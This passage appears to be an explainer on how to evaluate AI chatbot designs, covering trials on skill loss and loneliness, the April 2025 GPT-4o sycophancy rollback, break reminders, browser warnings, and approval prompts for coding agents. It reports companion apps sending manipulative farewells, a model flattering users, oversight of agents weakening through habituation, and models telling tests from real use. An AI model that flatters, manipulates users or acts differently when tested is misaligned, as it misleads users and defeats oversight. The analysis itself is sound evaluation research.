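| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
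|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57 | 73 | 20 | 11 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading | 168 | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 41 of 163 people from the control group and only six of 191 from the AI group. If everyone removed would have failed every final problem, both groups would have averaged about 55%, so in the worst case the exclusions explain the whole gap. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test given before anyone had the AI, and lost about 12% of each group. The gap in solve rates shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant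 (p = 0.24).

The AI may not have reduced anyone's ability. People in the control group had worked through the fraction problems themselves and seen the solution after each mistake, and one of the three final problems was an exact repeat. People who copied answers missed that practice, so their skill may have stayed the same while the control group improved. Missing practice matters a lot for a pupil, but less for an adult who doesn't need to get better at fractions.

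Skipping is also hard to interpret because pay didn't depend on the answers and participants faced no penalty for giving up. The final questions came moments after participants lost access to the AI, so the experiments can't show whether they would have persisted as usual the next day.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who got hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. The remaining 12% never used it and solved 89%. They had worked unaided, just as the control group had, so their 12-point lead over that group probably reflects differences between the people themselves, even though all the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start. Because people chose how to use the AI, those who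 wanted hints may also have been unusually able or motivated, so the results don't establish that chatbots should give hints instead of answers.

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, randomly assigned 132 participants to different amounts of AI help. In each puzzle, participants used a set of clues to work out the order of six objects. For 20 minutes, one group had no AI, another could ask it to reveal the position of one object per puzzle, and a third could ask for three. The AI was always right, but each request took a fifth of a point off the score for a solved puzzle. Everyone took an eight-minute test without AI before and after the 20 minutes.

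On the final test, people who had been allowed to have the AI reveal one position scored lower than those who had had no AI, while those allowed three did about as well as the no-AI group. The evidence that revealing one position did harm is weak (p = 0.08), but the harm is plausible because the position sometimes repeated information already in the clues, and asking for it interrupted people's reasoning. A developer planning a "hints only" mode should therefore test the actual hints, because a good hint explains a step and revealing a random position doesn't.

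The more informative help may have harmed people who started with below-average scores, even though the overall average doesn't show it. In this group, those given the help later placed 2.63 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.36 for those without AI. Among people who started with higher scores, the figures were 5.19 for those given the help and 4.82 for those without AI. These subgroups contained only about 20 people each, but the pattern is a reason to check whether help harms the people most likely to ask for it.

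Wu and colleagues also found that people who had asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles did worse afterwards than non-users with similar starting scores. The heavy users placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, against 4.99 for non-users, and took 116 seconds per puzzle instead of 78. The two groups may still have differed in ways that starting scores don't capture, because someone who gets stuck will ask for more help and learn less, even if the help does no harm.

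Skills might also fade over weeks. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025; presented at CHI 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed each item with a GPT-4o chatbot, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. They then judged four new items without the chatbot.

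The chatbot improved accuracy by 21% on the items people discussed with it. On new items, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower in week four than at the start, according to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*. Roughly a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at spotting fakes even as their performance declined, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the problem.

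All 67 people used the chatbot, so the study can't show how they would have done after a month without it. They may have been bored by the third session, or the later items may have been harder. Participants also judged each item alone before discussing it, and the accuracy of these first judgments did not change significantly over the month. It should have fallen if people had become worse at recognising fakes. They may instead have been tired or less careful by the end of each session.

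MIT News reports that people later did better on their own when the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, and the researchers recommend chatbots that coach. But the researchers did not assign anyone to a chatbot that only asked questions. Some participants may have prompted more questions from the chatbot because they were more engaged to begin with. A fair test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions, one that tries to persuade them, or no chatbot.

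### Weeks of chatbot use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also assigned the topic: anything the participant liked, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology).

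Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those who used text. People given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

Holding time equal weakens these comparisons, because being assigned to voice or text changed how long people talked. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Six minutes a day is ordinary with the engaging voice, but a text user who spends that long is unusually keen, so the comparison no longer involves similar people. Holding time equal also leaves out any harm the voice does by keeping people talking. A company deciding whether to release a voice should compare everyone assigned to it with everyone assigned to text, however long they talked.

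In the trial's most worrying results, participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to use it, so the extra time may not have caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. To find out whether the extra time does harm, researchers would have to vary it at random, for example by limiting half the participants to five minutes a day.

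Across all groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. They also first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so the trial could not detect any dependence that developed in the first few days.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or, as a control, playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

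The trial found no difference, but it could easily have missed a small one. With about 78 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people's scores), and a much lower chance of detecting one of 0.1 or 0.2.

Comparing the companion with word games, another solitary activity on a screen, helps to isolate the companion's effect. But if ten minutes of either activity replaced ten minutes with family, both groups could have become lonelier without any difference between them. Games might also bring people together if they compare scores with friends. To learn whether its app is better or worse than no app, a company would need a group that carries on as usual.

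Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of those who had played word games. This suggests that not everyone who tries a companion app gets hooked on it. But the researchers had chosen the app for these participants, and people who seek out a companion may respond differently.

### Paying people to stop

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The study excluded people who were unwilling to abstain for $40 a week.

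Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). In Fang and colleagues' trial, a change of that size would be about 0.08 points on a four-point loneliness scale. People who abstained for two weeks also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Their mood, general well-being and working hours did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group.

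Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked an AI. Only 7.7% of those who described their social lives mentioned turning to people instead, but this would explain how a tool for practical tasks could affect loneliness.

The three trials with loneliness as an outcome appear to disagree, but they made different comparisons.

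| Trial | Participants | Random comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, whether or not they already used ChatGPT | Voice or text, and type of topic | Small differences at equal usage |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | A companion or word games for 21 days | No difference detected |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 regular ChatGPT users | 14 days without AI or one | 0.10 standard deviations lower after 14 days without AI |

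Adding ten minutes of Replika to someone's day is different from removing an assistant they consult about work, shopping and cooking. Even if the two had equally large effects, the word-game trial was too small to detect a difference of 0.10. How long people had used AI may also matter, since abstaining reduced loneliness more among those with older ChatGPT accounts. If AI gradually replaces the habit of asking other people, giving it to someone for three weeks won't reproduce the effect.

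None of these trials tested a break reminder. The reminders California requires for minors change people's use much less than two weeks of abstinence does, so any effect on loneliness is likely to be smaller and would take a larger trial to detect.

Surveys can follow people for longer than experiments usually do, but without random assignment. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion platform Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily engaged with their chatbots spent less time with people and had lower well-being. The researchers measured later chatbot use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so they cannot tell whether the chatbots caused these differences. People who have already lost touch with friends may turn to a chatbot as a result. The finding is still a good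 reason to run longer experiments.

### Dropouts, broken rules and changing models

Dropouts can undo random assignment. In the deactivation experiment, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. Pay may explain the difference, since the bonus for abstaining was $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the control group.

Zhao and colleagues' statistical method assumes that the missing answers can be predicted from the data people did provide. The effect on loneliness could depend on this assumption. By a rough calculation, erasing the whole effect would require the control group's additional dropouts to have become about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, so the effect is credible, but a difference of less than 0.1 would be enough to make it non-significant.

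Similar dropout rates don't guarantee that the groups remain comparable. Of the 28 people who left the word-game trial, 12 had been using Replika and 16 had been playing games. If the Replika users left because the chats made them uncomfortable and the players left because they were bored, the people who stayed would differ between the groups. Guingrich and Graziano analysed only those who finished, as they had said in advance. Researchers can reduce the risk by paying people to answer the final survey even if they stopped the assigned activity.

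Participants also don't always follow instructions. Among those who finished the deactivation experiment, 81% of the two-week group abstained throughout, and 92% of the control group abstained for their single day. The extension could check people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device, but it couldn't detect the use of a different assistant on a phone. Guingrich and Graziano required time-stamped screenshots every day, paid bonuses for regular use and warned people who did the task on fewer than four days a week. Participants averaged 6.6 days, probably more than they would have without these measures.

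Dropping participants who use AI after being told to abstain would make the groups no longer comparable, because people who can go two weeks without AI probably have fewer deadlines than those who can't. Researchers usually avoid this problem with *intention-to-treat* analysis, which keeps everyone in their assigned group. It measures the effect of telling people to abstain, which is smaller than the effect of abstaining if many people don't comply. A company testing a break reminder also needs to know the effect of showing the reminder, since some real users will dismiss it.

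Demand effects, in which people give the answers they think the researchers want, are hard to avoid when participants know they have gone two weeks without AI. Zhao and colleagues had the control group go without AI for a day partly to reduce this problem, but one day without it creates weaker expectations than two weeks.

The AI may also change during the study. If an update reaches every group at once, the comparison remains fair, but the result is an average across two versions of the product. An update is a bigger problem in a study without a control group, such as Rani and colleagues' month-long study, because researchers could mistake a change in the chatbot for a change in the participants. Researchers can avoid this by using a fixed version of the model. If they must use a commercial app, they should record when updates occur and check whether results differ before and after.

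### Testing a design that keeps people talking

Companies routinely measure how long people use an app, but they can't tell from these figures whether a user is enjoying herself or finding it hard to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) avoided this problem by studying what happens after a user says goodbye, when she has made clear that she wants to go.

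They first had GPT-4o play the user in conversations on six popular companion apps and say goodbye after a few messages. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion sent a manipulative reply to keep the user from leaving. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie the companion had taken that day.

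The researchers then tested manipulative farewells in experiments with 3,300 US adults. These replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. In the final experiment, these farewells made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others. Needy and coercive messages had the worst effects.

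An A/B test that measured only engagement would have favoured the manipulative farewells. The experiments also measured harm and found some, but they did so by recording what people felt and intended after a short chat. They could not show whether users would actually leave, or whether months of guilt-inducing farewells would make them lonelier or more dependent.

In a four-week trial, researchers could randomly assign consenting adults to a companion app that says a plain goodbye or to one that uses a curiosity hook. They would leave out the coercive messages because there is already good reason to expect them to cause harm. The app would record how long people stayed after saying goodbye. Each week, participants would report their loneliness, their time with other people and whether they had used the app more than they meant to. The researchers would also survey anyone who deleted the app.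 The trial would need a rule for stopping early if participants showed signs of distress, and it would probably still miss rare harms.

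## Evidence from deployed systems

A/B tests avoid many of the weaknesses of experiments with paid participants because they run on a product's actual users. However, they don't always prevent bad releases. OpenAI ran an A/B test before releasing one of ChatGPT's worst updates.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed an update at the time. In offline evaluations, OpenAI scored the model on test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations mostly tested for harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced staff chatted with the model to see whether it felt right, which they called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences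 between pairs of answers and their patterns of use.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that there were several candidate versions. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

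Some of the staff who chatted with the model had doubts, though accounts differ on how clearly they expressed them. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and had opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over these impressions.

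OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then changed its review process, promising to block a launch over issues such as deception, hallucination or personality, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Volunteers can help find problems, but they choose to take part, so their reactions won't show how common a problem will be among all users.

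OpenAI's A/B test had real users and a comparison group, and it probably found correctly that people liked the new version. But people tend to prefer flattering answers, so the flattery that OpenAI needed to catch could itself have raised approval and return visits. A larger test using the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The test needed a measure that flattery would make worse, such as how often independent reviewers saw the model endorse a bad plan in a random sample of conversations.

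An A/B test also can't reveal a fault that both versions share. The version that OpenAI restored had come out in late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If HH had flattered users as much as its predecessor, even a good measure of flattery would have shown no difference. To detect the problem, OpenAI would have needed to compare both versions with a fixed standard.

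In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, because some people will regret advice that pleased them at the time. But satisfaction is still a form of approval, and someone who never learns that the advice was bad may stay satisfied with it.

Usage is just as hard to interpret. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment on a live platform in which giving some users a chatbot with a "relational" persona raised the number of sessions by about 7% and total time by about 11%. Messages increased by about 17% both among people who had come to socialise and among people exploring a subject. Those exploring a subject also created about 20% more files and goals, while what the service produced for those socialising changed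 little. The increase in messages alone would not have shown which group was getting more done.

OpenAI still wanted to increase usage after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A product team with that goal has a reason to reject a reminder that gets users to take breaks.

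### Break reminders

The idea for break reminders in ChatGPT came from a month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI in which the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Some people at the company thought the trial was too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea lapsed for months.

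The critics had a point, since the trial did not randomly assign people to longer or shorter use. But OpenAI could have A/B tested the reminder without first establishing whether heavy use caused the harm. A reminder that made people less lonely or helped them stop when they wanted to would have been worth having either way.

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes a message that asks users who have been chatting for a while whether it is a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI promised to keep adjusting the reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful", but published no test results with the announcement. No developer appears to have published a controlled test of break reminders since.

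Feedback buttons on a break reminder can't show whether the reminder works. One user may press "This was helpful" and keep chatting for two hours, while another may close the app without pressing anything. The share of people who stop soon after the reminder is also misleading, because many people who have been chatting for an hour are about to stop anyway. If 30% stop within ten minutes of seeing the reminder, but 27% of users in equally long sessions stop in the same period without one, its effect is only 3 percentage points.

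A randomised comparison would have to measure total chatting time, since some people who take a break will return an hour later. Researchers would also have to ask users how they felt, because a reminder could cut chatting time by annoying people who were enjoying a harmless conversation.

### Browser warnings and phishing training

Browser warnings have a longer record of testing, in the laboratory and in live use. When a browser can't confirm a website's identity, it warns the user that someone may be intercepting the connection. The cause is often harmless, such as an expired certificate.

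In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) had 100 people carry out tasks that triggered browser security warnings, including a task on a bank's website. The researchers' own two warnings worked better than the existing ones, but many people in every group still continued to the site. More than half of those who saw the Firefox 3 warning continued to the bank's website.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used telemetry, the usage data that browsers send to their makers, to examine more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Firefox users continued past about a third of certificate warnings. For malware and phishing warnings, Firefox users continued past about a tenth and Chrome users about a quarter. The results contradicted the common belief, encouraged by laboratory studies, that people nearly always ignore security warnings.

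Participants in a laboratory may continue because they want to finish the task and assume that the researchers will keep them from harm. The two Firefox figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the browser had changed by 2013 and its users saw warnings on all kinds of sites.

Chrome users continued past 70.2% of certificate warnings, about twice the Firefox rate, and telemetry couldn't show why. The two browsers' warnings looked different, and their users may have differed too. Firefox could also remember that a user had accepted a site, so it didn't have to warn her about that site again. *Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Reeder and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of design by showing different warnings to Chrome users. Showing them a copy of Firefox's warning closed between a third and a half of the gap.

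Repetition also weakens warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) recorded people's brain activity and eye movements over a working week. Attention fell as people saw more warnings and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps also heeded warnings less over time, but those who saw warnings whose appearance kept changing heeded them for longer. A company could vary the look of its chatbot notice too, but it would need a test lasting weeks to see whether that helped.

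Training may also have less effect at work than its designers hope. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health. The researchers sent ten rounds of simulated phishing emails and showed training material to employees who fell for one, except those in the control group. Trained employees failed later tests only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, and most people spent very little time on the training.

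The trial's size made this result informative. If 15% of untrained employees fall for an email, detecting a drop of 1.7 percentage points from a single email takes about 6,600 people per group. A trial with 200 people would probably have shown no significant difference, and supporters of the training could have replied that it was too small to detect even a large benefit. Because the emails were simulated, the researchers also knew that every click was a mistake, which they could not have known from telemetry.

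### Approval prompts for AI agents

Coding agents ask for permission before they run certain commands, so developers make the same decision repeatedly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in making manual approval look bad. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% and reports that 47.7% of software practitioners in its own survey believed they read permission requests carefully.

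A high approval rate can come from either careful or careless review. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. Someone who rejects 3% of requests at random has the same 97% approval rate as Claude Code's users, but catches only 3% of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic also ran a test in which the correct response was known in advance. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the request changed, so approving the command did no damage. Testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

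The drop looks like habituation, but unless the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous command, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, even if they didn't know what for, and that usually makes people more careful.

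Approval rates leave out people who turn permission requests off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve every request in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do this more often, but according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), they also interrupt the agent more often. Some may have stopped reading requests because they watch the agent's work instead, which a count of approvals would not show.

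Reading an approval request carefully doesn't help if it contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. A ten-second delay wouldn't reveal what that code does, but a list of the files it would change might. These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people don't report approvals that turn out fine.

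In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Over roughly the same months, approval of code written by people in the same projects fell.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, though they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. Their evidence doesn't rule that out, because better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, since reviewers comment mainly on what they want changed. If only the agents were improving, approval would rise for their code but not for people's. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could count the bugs later found in approved code, or insert known faults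 into code under review, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command.

### What conversation logs show

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined what people do after a chatbot answers them. It used two collections of real conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one from users who had agreed to have their chats recorded. A language model classified each user's next message. "What is your source?" counted as checking, "The notice says Monday" as challenging, and carrying on without objection as accepting.

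Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of 368,644 replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Checks and challenges clustered in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five replies to such answers, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Sceptical conversations were more common in technical help than in writing.

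The chatbots often invoked research, reports or experts without offering anything users could check. Biswas and Lin's software detected such language in 31.9% of the answers but a written web address in only 1.33%. The first figure is probably too high, because a small check suggested that about a third of the detections were mistaken. The second may be too low, because the collections may have lost some links that users originally saw. Still, a notice telling people to check the sources would be of little use when an answer provides none.

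In the logs, users' odds of checking an answer rather than accepting it were only about 10% higher when the answer expressed uncertainty. In the short experiments, though, hedged wording greatly reduced how often people relied on an answer. The experiments could still be right, because Biswas and Lin counted many kinds of hedge, and chatbots hedge more on some questions than on others. A person who doubts an answer may also ignore it without replying.

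A log records only what people type. If a user confirms an answer on a government website in another tab and then asks her next question, she is counted as accepting the answer. If a verification notice led 20 more users in every 100 to check answers this way, the log would show no change. The notice could even look harmful if people who used to ask "Are you sure?" went to the official page instead.

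Biswas and Lin also had to exclude answers that received no reply, so their data omit the last answer in every conversation that ended with one, which may be the answer the user acts on. They also didn't establish which answers were wrong, so we can't tell from the 28.7% whether people questioned the right ones. A chatbot that makes more mistakes would probably be challenged more often, and a developer who treated challenges as a sign of healthy scepticism would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had improved.

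Logs are still useful for planning experiments. For example, a company could find in its logs that users question technical answers much more than other answers, and use that to decide where to test the notice first.

### How many users it takes to see a rare harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

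A study can easily miss something this rare. If it affects a share p of users, the chance of seeing at least one case among n randomly chosen people is:

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a group makes up 0.15% of users, a trial needs about 2,000 randomly chosen people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of that group. For a group that makes up 0.07%, it needs about 4,300. A trial with 981 people, the size of the one by MIT and OpenAI, would have a 23% chance of including nobody from the 0.15% group.

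Researchers need many more people to tell whether an intervention changes how often the harm occurs. The table assumes a two-sided 5% test with 80% power and an event that affects 0.15% of the control arm.

| Reduction caused by the intervention | Share affected with the intervention | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.075% | 31,000 |
| A third | 0.10% | 78,000 |
| A tenth | 0.135% | 990,000 |

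Only a large platform can run a trial of that size, and these figures assume that it can identify every case correctly. If its software detects 90% of affected users and wrongly flags one in 1,000 unaffected users, it will flag about 0.235% of the control arm, and more than 40% of those flags will be false alarms. An intervention that halves the number of true cases will then reduce flags by only 29%, so the trial will need about 69,000 people per arm instead of 31,000.

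OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It also tests the model before release on conversations chosen because they are hard for it. After an update in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT's replies fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often in several kinds of sensitive conversation. This is good evidence that the replies changed as OpenAI wanted, but it doesn't show how many people in distress then called a friend or a helpline.

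For many interventions, the practical alternative to measuring a rare harm is to measure something more common that tends to come before it. Every user of a companion chatbot can rate their loneliness, so a trial of a break reminder needs far fewer people to detect a change in average loneliness than a change in suicidal crises. The company should still have clinicians review each serious case, because an average can hide them.

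### Releasing an intervention in stages

OpenAI rolled out the HH update to all its users within two days. A slower release would have exposed fewer people to it, and withholding it from a randomly chosen group would have made its effects easier to measure.

Suppose the verification notice has passed the company's pre-release study. The company shows it to 20,000 of its chatbot's four million weekly users, chosen at random, and compares them with another 20,000 who don't see it. After a month without serious problems, the company expands each group to 200,000. It then gives the notice to everyone except the control group, who go without it for another six months.

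The first stage can reveal technical faults and large effects. For a harm that normally affects 0.15% of users, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 0.28%, nearly double. In the second stage, the company could detect a rise to about 0.19%. Keeping each user in the same group throughout also helps measure habituation. In the seventh month, the company can compare people who have had the notice since the start with people who got it later, while both groups are using the same version of the chatbot.

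After release, the company no longer knows in advance which answers are wrong, so it can't repeat the main measurement from the pre-release study. It can instead have experts check a random sample of answers from each group. A week after each of those answers, it can ask the user whether she acted on it and what happened. It should also count refund disputes, complaints and visits to official sources, and ask some users whether they ignored an answer that turned out to be right.

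A notice that makes people look for mistakes may lead them to complain more, even as it helps them avoid losses. If complaints rise while confirmed losses fall, the notice is probably working. The company should also compare survey response rates between groups, since people who lost money may be more willing to reply.

Before the first stage, the company should write down what would make it pause. It might pause if confirmed losses are clearly higher with the notice, or if users follow correct answers much less often than they did in the pre-release study. A single severe case should prompt a review by people who can read the conversation. The company can still track ratings and daily use to see whether people find the notice irritating, but an increase in either shouldn't outweigh evidence of harm.

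If the company checks the results five times, testing for a difference at the usual 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each check brings that chance back to 5%. This stricter threshold makes sense for declaring the notice a success. For a decision to pause, the company may prefer the 5% level, because removing one line of text for a week does little harm if the alarm is false.

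The control group raises an ethical problem, especially since few of its members will have knowingly agreed to take part. The company can justify withholding the notice while it is unsure that the benefit seen in paid participants also occurs in ordinary use, but it should set an end date and stop sooner if the benefit becomes clear. It shouldn't withhold a crisis helpline from people who talk about suicide, but it can compare two ways of presenting the helpline to them.

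A staged release can also uncover problems in the model that earlier tests missed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. When the company replaces the model, it can keep a small, newly chosen control group for a few weeks to see whether the notice still helps.
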